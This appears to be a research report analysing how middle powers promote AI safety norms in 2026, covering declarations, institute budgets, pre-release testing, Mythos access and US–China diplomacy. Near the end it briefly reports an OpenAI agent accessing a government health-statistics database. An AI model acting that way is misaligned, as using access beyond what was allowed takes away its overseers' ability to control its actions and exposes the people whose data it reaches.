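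Micaelsen's answer explains why Norway acted, but not why the texts are so loose. The critics are right that nothing in them is enforceable. The Seoul commitments were not enforceable either, but their deadline seems to have led several companies to publish safety frameworks. Neither 2026 declaration has a deadline. The signatories could, for example, have asked for the first standardised test results by the Geneva summit, which would have given journalists and watchdogs something to check. The lack of a deadline may matter more than the lack of sanctions, because sanctions against American companies were never an option.

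### How close the declarations are to a tipping point

Finnemore and Sikkink saw norms begin to tip once about a third of states had adopted them, which would be about 64 of the UN's 193 members. The Call for Control lists 22 names, but Finland appears twice and the Commission is not a state, so 20 states signed, or about 10% of UN members.

| Way of counting | States | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|
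| Call for Control, launch list | 20 | 10% |
| Either declaration | 24 | 12% |
| Either declaration, plus all other EU members | 42 | 22% |
| Rough tipping point | 64 | 33% |

The third row is generous, since von der Leyen's signature does not commit the EU's member states. Even so, it falls 22 states short.

Støre was still texting other leaders to ask for their support, which is typical of an emerging norm. Support has not grown steadily. In 2024, 27 countries, including the United States, endorsed the ministers' text in Seoul, more than have signed either declaration of 2026.

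The count is not enough to predict what happens next, because the one-third figure is only a rough pattern. The first governments to sign are usually the easiest to persuade, so the next 40 could take much longer than the first 24. Signing also demands less than supporting the landmine ban did, which meant preparing to give up a weapon. Moldova or Sierra Leone gives up nothing by asking American companies to test their models.

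Even 64 signatures would not include the two critical states, the United States and China. In September the United States rejected the idea of global controls, while China did not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). A signature from either would be better evidence of the norm's prospects than 40 more from countries that train no frontier models.

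### The Secretary-General's deadline and the British G20

On 23 November António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The declarations set no such deadline. He had already described uncontrolled AI as one of three existential risks facing humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises.

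The request goes beyond the Call for Control, which only asks UN members to explore an institution. But a Secretary-General can't make governments negotiate, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue a deadline that someone else set. The UN has also scheduled only one two-day session of the Global Dialogue, in May 2027.

Britain may offer a better opportunity, since it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Stanciuc reported that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement in 2027. Britain had not signed the Call for Control by then, but it did sign the Paris Call. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that London wanted to take international AI norms to the G20. Three days later, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent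 on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate more closely on AI security and international governance, among other subjects.

The G20 includes both critical states, and Britain would start with some support there. Of the 19 member countries, Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey signed the Call for Control, and Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Call. Incident reporting is the most promising subject to begin with, because both declarations cover it and a government can report an incident without letting foreigners inspect its companies' models. But the G20 works by consensus, and South Korea's experience at APEC suggests that this could weaken a declaration. Eleven member countries, including the United States and China, have signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call, and any of them could insist on removing the passages about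 dangerous models.

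## What do these states gain, and what does it cost them?

If one government persuades frontier developers to be more careful, every country becomes safer, including those that spent nothing. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and it tempts governments to free-ride by letting others pay for it. Yet Britain, South Korea, France and Canada have paid for summits, institutes or research, and Switzerland is about to host a summit.

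Part of the answer is that the price is low. A government has reason to act when

*p* × *B* + *g* > *c*

Here *B* is what the country would save by avoiding an AI disaster, *p* is how much the government's efforts reduce the chance of one, *g* is anything the country gains privately, and *c* is the cost. If a disaster would cost Switzerland 100 billion francs, the Geneva summit, at about 6 million francs, would pay for itself by lowering the chance of one by 0.006 percentage points. The 100 billion is invented, and nobody could measure so small an effect, but the example shows that even a very small reduction in risk could justify a summit's cost.

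Switzerland would still be tempted to free-ride, because it would be just as safe if another country hosted the same summit. Private gains help explain why one government volunteers while another waits. Governments may also act from conviction, the motive Finnemore and Sikkink stress, but outsiders can rarely tell whether they do.

| Possible private gain | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Standing | Other governments offer the state roles it did not have before |
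| Investment | Investors commit new money, give the summit as a reason, and build something |
| Early access to models | The state's testers get models sooner than similar states that promoted no norms |
| A seat in later negotiations | The state chairs or drafts, or hears about decisions in advance |
| Expertise | Its staff can run tests that they could not run before |
| Credit with voters | Polls or election results improve because of the work |

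States that promote safety norms often have other attractions, such as cheap electricity or an alliance with the United States. The fairest comparison is therefore with similar states that did not promote these norms.

### France's 109 billion euros

During the Paris summit in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Reuters listed pledges including €20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield and up to €50 billion in financing from the United Arab Emirates. Those two pledges made up almost two-thirds of the total, and both were plans for the years ahead.

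Some of the money had already been promised. The list includes more than €1.2 billion that Amazon pledged in May 2024 at Choose France, an annual event where Macron courts foreign investors. That pledge was part of a €6 billion plan to build cloud infrastructure by 2031.

Companies had built only a small part of the promised capacity by 2026. According to NVIDIA, which supplies the chips, Mistral's first site was running with 18,000 of its GB200 systems. Mistral was still building a 44-megawatt data centre south of Paris. A 1.4-gigawatt campus, about 32 times as large, was only planned. Its backers include MGX, an Emirati investment company. In June, Boursorama's *En France, l'arrivée d'énormes centres de données bouscule les territoires* (2026) described the spread of giant data centres across France as still to come. Nobody seems to have published how much investors have spent in total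 so far.

The gain in employment looks small. *Data centers* (Montor, 2026) cites the research firm Trendeo, which counted €67 billion of data-centre investment in France in 2025, for 2,800 jobs. That is about €24 million per job. The industry, however, promises 50,000 direct jobs by 2030.

France also attracts this kind of money without an AI summit. At Choose France in June 2026, foreign investors pledged €93 billion, including up to €75 billion from Japan's SoftBank, according to The Paypers. *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) gives a higher total for AI and data centres, and Chang warns that grid connections and permits could delay the projects. Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) reported further data-centre announcements in November.

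Electricity explains the investment in France better than diplomacy does. CONSTRUCTIONBTP's *La France confirme son attractivité pour les data centers* (2026) notes that more than 95% of French power is low-carbon, which suits companies that need a lot of it. The summit probably gave investors a date and an audience for their announcements. The investment can't have been a reward for promoting safety, since France had removed most of that subject from the summit's agenda.

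### Summit and institute budgets

Switzerland hopes for a similar benefit from the Geneva summit. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost at nearly 6 million francs. Albert Rösti, whose department leads the preparations, told a business audience in September that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects. He also wanted to showcase Swiss companies, as Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported. His remarks are good evidence of a private motive, but there is no evidence yet that investors will respond.

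An institute that tests models costs far more than a summit. Britain's science and technology ministry, DSIT, has allocated its AI Security Institute £240 million over the four years to 2029/30. Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute* gives early figures for Australia and the United States, and Edaily (2026), a Korean newspaper, compares how many people evaluate models.

| Country | Money | Evaluation staff |
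|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year | 200 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | No figure |
| South Korea | 27.4 billion won (about $20 million) planned for 2027, for all of the science ministry's work on AI safety and trust | 6 |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | No figure |
| United States | $10 million at the start | 34 |

These figures cover different periods and activities, but the gap between Britain and the rest is too wide for those differences to explain. Britain's institute receives more than ten times Canada's yearly average. The Geneva summit will cost roughly a tenth of the British institute's yearly spending.

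South Korea's budget shows how little a government may spend on AI safety compared with its other AI plans. Park (2026) reported in the *Electronic Times* that the science ministry plans to spend 224 won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 for every won on safety and trust, up from 36 won in 2024. Safety spending is due to rise by 36%, but spending on performance and infrastructure will more than double. Part of the increase is for a 4.7 trillion won project to build a frontier model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). If the project succeeds, South Korea may no longer be an AI middle power.

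Even small budgets have bought some expertise. By late 2025 Canada's institute had started 13 projects with the National Research Council, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of AI agents, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). It also supplied Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu for the institute network's multilingual tests. The Korean institute has assessed the country's own foundation models, checked AI systems for the technology company Kakao and the National Assembly before deployment, and studied the safety of agents with researchers in Singapore. Its funding was due to rise sharply in 2026, according to Yoo's *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (2025).

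### Testing before release

An institute's staff learn the most when they test a model before release, while the developer can still fix the problems they find. Britain's institute has had more of this access than any other outside the United States. This access began with promises that four developers made at Bletchley. In September 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

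Developers grant this access voluntarily, so they can withhold it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* calls this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision, which may be an exception. But the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute "has no teeth" if it depends on companies volunteering their models.

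South Korea's institute is still trying to gain the access to companies' models that Britain fears losing. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea (2026) in November that companies do not give an institute access just because it wants to run a test. Kim thinks Korea must win access through diplomacy, rules and better testing. The institute can't approve or block a release. It has asked the government for an isolated facility where Korean companies could test their models safely. Canada's institute has an agreement with Cohere, but Cohere does not train frontier models.

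### The scramble for Mythos

In spring 2026 many governments wanted to use a frontier model as well as test one. On 7 April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Governments and companies wanted to use it to check their own systems before attackers had anything similar, but Anthropic limited access to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing.

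Britain's institute had access to the model that month and published an evaluation of it. South Korea had no access. The lawmaker Lee Hae-min complained that Britain had gained access through its safety institute while Korea, which aims to be one of the world's top three AI powers, had not (Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met with Anthropic while no Canadian department was on the list. He would not tell The Logic whether he had asked to join.

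The White House also had a say. At the end of April it opposed a plan to expand the programme to 120 organisations, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Officials worried about misuse and whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the service for federal agencies. When Korean ministries and agencies met Anthropic on 11 May, Digital Today named the White House's opposition and the lack of a formal agreement with the company as obstacles.

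On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reported that Canada joined through its Centre for Cyber Security. South Korea joined through its internet security agency, alongside several large companies. Neither country joined through its safety institute.

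The new arrangement ran into trouble within ten days. The American order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to shut down two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, imposed export controls on every location outside the United States (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, confirmed that they still had the older preview, but the Korean government had to work out what the order meant for its participation. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government had approved, according to Fortune (2026).

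### Skill, alliance or hosting

Technical skill is a good explanation for Britain's early lead. In May, while Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the EU, Cambridge researcher Harry Law suggested the company wanted only the best outside testers. He called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said the British institute had a proven record (quoted in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). But skill doesn't explain what happened in September, when the institute was no less capable than in April. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart.

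Friendship with the United States explains the June list better. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries and described them as friendly to Washington, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Most are American allies. The 14 include Belgium, New Zealand and Sweden, which have never hosted a summit in the Bletchley series and have no testing body comparable to Britain's. Singapore, which leads some of the institute network's joint tests, is not among them, though the list may be incomplete. However, the American order ten days later made no exception for allies.

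There is much less evidence that hosting a summit helps a state gain access. France, India and South Korea had all hosted summits by April, but none of them is known to have had access then. They later gained it alongside countries that had hosted no summits. Attending may have helped a little, since Korea's talks in May followed up a conversation between its science minister and Anthropic's chief executive at the New Delhi summit (Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues*).

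Britain is the only country where hosting may have mattered, because it used the Bletchley summit to get developers to agree to testing. But Britain was also an American ally and hired skilled testers early, and one case is not enough to separate the effects of hosting, the alliance and early hiring. Britain might have reached the same agreements in private meetings, although the summit gave the companies a reason to agree by a certain date.

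Belonging to the network also didn't bring advance warning of American decisions. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates at the network's July meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant information from the US government before it took similar steps again. Mark Carney drew a broader lesson after the June order, saying "It is never a good idea to have one option" (quoted in Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

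### Costs outside the budget

Governments rarely publish how much official time their diplomacy takes. The Geneva summit occupies three Swiss federal departments and a special delegate for at least ten months. The burden is heaviest for small institutes. If South Korea sends two of its six evaluators to a joint exercise, it loses a third of its testing staff until the exercise ends.

American displeasure is harder to establish. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. It could therefore see a British-led network that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. British officials reportedly suspect that the companies are aligning themselves with the Trump administration. If they are right, the British institute's success has become a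 liability. But there are other possible explanations, and the June order applied to every foreign country, whether or not it had promoted safety norms. There is no documented case of Washington punishing a state for hosting a summit or signing a declaration on AI safety.

A state also loses credibility if it asks other countries to do what it doesn't require at home. Canada has no AI law, Mistral had still not published its promised framework in June 2026, and critics can easily quote South Korea's spending ratio against it. Nobody has shown that another government rejected a proposal for this reason, but domestic opponents have already used this kind of inconsistency in their arguments. Park's figures came from Lee Ju-hee, a member of South Korea's governing party.

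There is no evidence that promoting AI safety wins leaders credit with voters that might offset these costs. Rishi Sunak hosted the Bletchley summit and co-chaired the one in Seoul, then lost a general election six weeks later for reasons that had little to do with AI. Meyer observed that the Canadian prime minister avoided governance at the Paris summit and promoted Canada as a business partner. He evidently expected investment to be more popular.

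### Gains and costs by state

In this table, "documented" means a record shows the cost, or shows the gain and connects it to the state's work on AI safety. "Plausible" means the connection is an inference. "Unsupported" means there is no good evidence for it.

| State | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Testing some frontier models before release (documented); coordinating the institute network (documented); credit with voters (unsupported) | £60 million a year (documented); American displeasure (plausible) |
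| Canada | Research and joint testing (documented); standing through Yoshua Bengio's work (plausible); access to Mythos as a reward (unsupported) | C$50 million over five years (documented); credibility lost for want of an AI law (plausible) |
| France | Earlier or larger investment pledges from hosting (plausible); investment as a reward for promoting safety (unsupported) | Subjects dropped to keep the United States at Évian (documented); credibility lost over Mistral (plausible) |
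| South Korea | Skill in evaluating models (documented); co-chairing the UN Dialogue in 2027 (plausible); access to Mythos as a reward (unsupported) | 27.4 billion won planned for 2027 (documented); scarce testers' time (plausible) |
| Switzerland | International attention (plausible); new investment (unsupported so far) | Nearly 6 million francs and the time of three departments (documented) |
| Singapore | Leading joint tests (documented); access to Mythos as a reward (unsupported) | Displeasure in Washington or Beijing (unsupported) |

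### What would have come anyway

Roles in shared institutions are the gains that depended most on norm promotion. If governments had not agreed in Seoul to form a network of safety institutes, Britain could not coordinate it, and Canada and Singapore could not have joined its tests. South Korea's role as co-chair of the UN Dialogue depended less clearly on norm promotion, because El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session without having hosted a summit.

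These states gain expertise partly from working with other countries, but mostly from spending at home. A government can hire evaluators and test its own country's models without trying to persuade anyone abroad. Joint exercises add results that a single institute would struggle to produce, such as comparisons across ten languages.

France would probably have attracted most of its data centres anyway, and Canada and South Korea would probably have received Mythos in June 2026 even if they had never promoted a safety norm. These are the largest and most sought-after benefits, but they can't explain much of the effort unless governments misjudged what hosting a summit would bring. Rösti's hopes for Geneva suggest that some governments expect hosting to attract investment.

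These states promote norms more because it takes little effort than because they gain much from it. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control with text messages, telephone calls and their officials' time, so they needed to gain very little themselves for it to be worthwhile.

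## How much did the United States and China change their behaviour?

Promoting a norm requires little of a middle power, but a standard for frontier AI also has to influence the United States and China. Both governments have changed their behaviour since early 2023. They have signed some of the summit texts, set up bodies to work on AI safety and, in September 2026, agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. But the United States has reversed part of what it did, neither country lets foreign governments verify what its developers do, and most of the larger steps were more likely caused by something other than a summit.

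### Six steps and three tests

A great power's response to a norm can range from sending a junior minister to a meeting to letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. The scale below orders responses roughly by how much the government gives up.

| Step | What counts |
|---|---|
| 1. Attends | Officials who speak for the government take part |
| 2. Signs | The government endorses the text |
| 3. Repeats the language | The norm's terms appear in the government's own laws, speeches or agreements |
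| 4. Builds an institution | The government sets up a body to work on the problem and keeps it going |
| 5. Binds its own companies | Developers at home must take the precaution |
| 6. Accepts outside checks | Foreigners or an international body can verify compliance |

Governments don't take the steps on this scale in order. China had binding rules for AI companies before it attended any AI safety summit, and the United States has moved both up and down the scale. Each step therefore needs a separate assessment.

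When a government reaches a step, its behaviour has changed, but a middle power may not have caused the change. Three tests help establish whether it did. The first is whether the change came after the middle power acted and officials were not already preparing it. The second is what reasons officials give for the change, although a minister thanking a host is weak evidence because ministers routinely do so. The third is whether something else would have produced the same step.

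Shared wording is weak evidence that the summits influenced a government unless the wording is distinctive. In November 2026 Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that AI should always remain under human control. This resembles the summit declarations, but Chinese government guidelines on AI ethics contained nearly the same phrase in September 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit.

### Conduct at seven meetings

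| Meeting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Vice President Kamala Harris attended; signed | A vice-minister attended; signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed all three government texts | Sent a representative to the ministers' session; signed nothing |
| Paris, February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance attended; did not sign | A vice-premier attended; signed |
| Security Council, September 2025 | Rejected centralised international control | Supported a leading role for the UN |
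| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Security Council, September 2026 | Opposed a pause and global governance | Called for shared global governance |
| Paris talks, November 2026 | Treasury secretary took part; did not sign | Did not sign |

Rishi Sunak took a political risk by inviting China to Bletchley over the objections of some politicians in his own party. He argued that a serious effort had to include all the leading AI powers. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended the first day, and China signed a declaration that described AI's risks, including catastrophic harm. On the second day, the hosts held a smaller session for like-minded governments and companies, which agreed on the main remedy, testing models before release. China was not part of that agreement.

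Since then, the strength of a text has not determined whether the two powers signed it. The United States signed the demanding texts in Seoul but refused the much milder one in Paris, while China signed only the Paris text. The American reversal followed a change of president. In Paris, Vance said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". China's choice in Seoul is harder to explain, but it took no part in the leaders' session, where most of the participants were American allies.

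The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration, the first time since Bletchley that they had signed the same summit declaration. During the summit, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) had predicted no meaningful agreement on governance because the event had too many agendas and was too crowded, with Indian officials expecting a quarter of a million people. The declaration asked for voluntary measures led by industry. Neither government had to change anything to sign it, so their signatures are weak evidence that they accepted a norm. That same week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI.

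The Security Council meetings allow a better comparison because they took place in the same forum, before and after the AI incidents of July 2026. The second meeting was more specific. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes expertise in cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

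The great powers hardly changed their behaviour. Kratsios said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). He also warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". IANS's *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'* (2026) reported that Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that there was no global government. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises the Chinese position as a call for shared global governance. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls.

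France did bring loss of control before the Council, where both powers had to take a public position on it. Attention to the subject was also growing without French help. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements at that year's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, compared with five statements four years earlier.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris talks but did not sign the result. In a speech in New York the next day, he said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The United States was willing to discuss with China much of what it would not sign with its allies, so it seems to object more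 to multilateral commitments than to testing or incident reports.

### The American institute and the orders over models

The American safety institute is the US institution that a summit most plausibly helped to create. Harris announced it in London on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened and less than a week after Sunak had announced a British one. Two days before her speech, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests.

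The order only partly passes the timing test. The White House had said in July 2023 that it was preparing one, so the summit did not create the policy, but it did give the administration a date to aim for and an audience to impress. The institute is more closely connected to the summit, because the United States chose the same kind of body as Britain in the same week. Even so, Biden's officials were already worried about frontier models and might have set up a similar body within a few months without the summit.

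Within days of the first summit, the United States had an AI safety institute and a binding reporting duty for its AI developers. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation.

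The institute's work changed less than its name. CAISI stayed inside NIST and continued to test models, though one of its first large public evaluations was of a Chinese competitor, DeepSeek, whose models it judged less capable and less secure than American ones. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, so it now has agreements with more developers than it had under Biden. The Trump administration rejects the language of AI safety, but it has kept and extended government testing of models, one of the practices that language was meant to promote.

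Trump's own executive order on frontier AI, signed on 2 June 2026, goes in the same direction but requires nothing of companies. It creates a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can voluntarily give the federal government access to them for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licences or permits. Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not directly mention testing and gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. NIST only has to be consulted, and it is unclear whether CAISI's evaluators will get the new access.

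Ten days later the administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models. It had already opposed wider access to Mythos Preview, and it later approved the first partners who could use GPT-5.6. These interventions were tougher than anything a summit had asked for, and they show that Washington can stop a frontier developer within hours. But they are poor evidence that the norm had spread to Washington. Middle powers had asked for tests, thresholds and public explanations, whereas the administration decided who could use a model without committing itself to any general rule. Foreign governments also lost access to models that some of them wanted for their own defence.

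American states have done more to bind developers. California's law requires safety frameworks, and officials in California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues. But in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome.

### China's rules, its safety association and its global body

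China regulated its AI companies early and for its own reasons. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than three months before the Bletchley summit. A company offering a public service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its model with the authorities. The rules deal mostly with illegal content, personal data and political stability. They give the Chinese government more power over a model's release than any federal law gives the US government, but a model could pass the assessment and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

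The voluntary commitments by Chinese industry are better evidence of outside influence. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed them in December 2024 through an alliance that works closely with the government. This was seven months after the Seoul commitments, and that timing is consistent with a response to them, although the firms could have copied American competitors instead. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, which suggests that some Chinese firms found a domestic version easier to accept than a British and South Korean one.

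In February 2025 China launched its AI Safety and Development Association on the sidelines of the Paris summit. The association links existing universities and research institutes, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its founders presented it as China's counterpart to the safety institutes abroad. It has no authority over companies. Foreign governments had been asking whom to talk to in China, and they can now talk to the association. This is the clearest case of middle-power convening leading to a new Chinese body, because China would have had little reason to build a counterpart to the foreign institutes, or to launch it at a summit, if it had no interest in their network. China still does not belong to that network.

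China has put more political effort into an organisation of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and the first governments signed its founding agreement a year later. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, had already called for tests, human control and a larger role for developing countries.

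The specialists whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the organisation had few high-level signatories, mostly from large emerging economies, with no Western members and few African ones. Some said it was more about appearances than commitments. They thought China had done more to help other countries by releasing models that anyone can download. Chinese officials present the organisation as an alternative to an exclusive club, and its main subjects are access and development. This focus follows China's long-standing policy more closely than any safety summit. If the summits contributed, they did so by showing Beijing that a state can gain standing by convening others on AI.

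### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due by November, and to set up a channel for incidents. This is the most concrete step the two powers have taken together on AI. Both governments confirmed the agreement, China through its state news agency, Xinhua, in *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

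Some people compared the US-China AI safety channel to the Cold War telephone line between Washington and Moscow. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such working groups could stop a problem from escalating.

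The dates make it hard to credit the middle powers with the channel. Norway and Finland published the Call for Control on Monday 21 September, and the Security Council met that Wednesday. Bessent had already discussed the channel with Chinese officials over the previous weekend. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported the result on the same Monday. Officials may have known that the Call was coming, but they were working on the idea before it was published. The July incidents came earlier still.

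Earlier diplomacy may have helped. Xinhua wrote of the "next round" of the dialogue, which implies at least one before it. The two governments had also held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in 2024. Switzerland provided the venue, but the talks resulted from an agreement between Biden and Xi.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour and came three days after Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant who thought farm trade was an easier subject for the two leaders than AI and chips.

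The next day, Bessent announced the main result on AI, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military action autonomously. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article does not mention military decisions or any agreement about them.

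The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one describes a commitment. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that someone approved the operation the week before.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Middle powers have also run a separate series of summits on the military use of AI, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The Netherlands held the first with South Korea's help, three months before the G7 launched the Hiroshima Process. These summits are useful evidence because the great powers have faced a similar request three times.

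| Summit | Host | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain | 35 of the 85 attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Support stayed level between 2023 and 2024 and then fell by more than two-fifths. The United States and China both endorsed the first text, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third. In Finnemore and Sikkink's model, a norm can fail before it reaches the tipping point, and this one has so far moved away from that point. The first text was a modest call to action and the second was more practical, which may explain China's refusal. That difference does not explain the American refusal in 2026, because the Trump administration was by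 then refusing or leaving international commitments on many subjects.

The 2024 Seoul text included a statement on the importance of human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not endorse the text. Two months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. South Korea could claim some influence, since the Lima agreement covered the same subject and came after the Seoul summit. But the United States had adopted the principle as policy in 2022 and had been pressing China to accept it, so the two countries would probably have reached the agreement without the summit.

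If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen understanding extends the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to major military action in general. Both powers had already declined to endorse the Spanish text, so they again agreed with each other on something close to what they would not sign in a larger group.

American domestic policy moved both towards and away from AI safety norms. Pentagon rules already required commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons. In June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum that told the Pentagon to update those rules within 90 days. According to Tanner and colleagues, it also ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A developer that tried to hold the armed forces to a stricter standard would therefore risk losing its government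 contracts.

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. Governments have held them in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons, and a group of experts has been working on the elements of a possible agreement. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

The talks work by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia can each block a text. Many smaller states and campaign groups have pressed for a treaty, and their persistence has helped keep the subject under discussion. By taking part in the talks, the United States and China have reached the first step of the scale. Whether they go further will depend on whether governments agree on a text and whether it bans a weapon that either power wants.

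### Incidents, politics, companies and rivalry

The AI incidents of 2026 are the strongest rival explanation for that autumn's diplomacy. They came first, and officials cited them. Barrot said France called the Security Council meeting because of them, and he described the meeting as the first stage of an irreversible effort at regulation. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Two governments would also be expected to want a channel for AI incidents after a series of them. But the incidents cannot explain anything from 2023 to 2025, and they did not lead Washington to sign the Paris Call.

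Domestic politics explains most of the American reversals. Similar hosts asked the United States to endorse similar things under both presidents, and it mostly agreed under Biden and refused under Trump. No middle power could have prevented that change. Chinese politics is harder to observe, but China's support for the UN and for developing countries' access to AI has barely changed since 2023, whoever was hosting.

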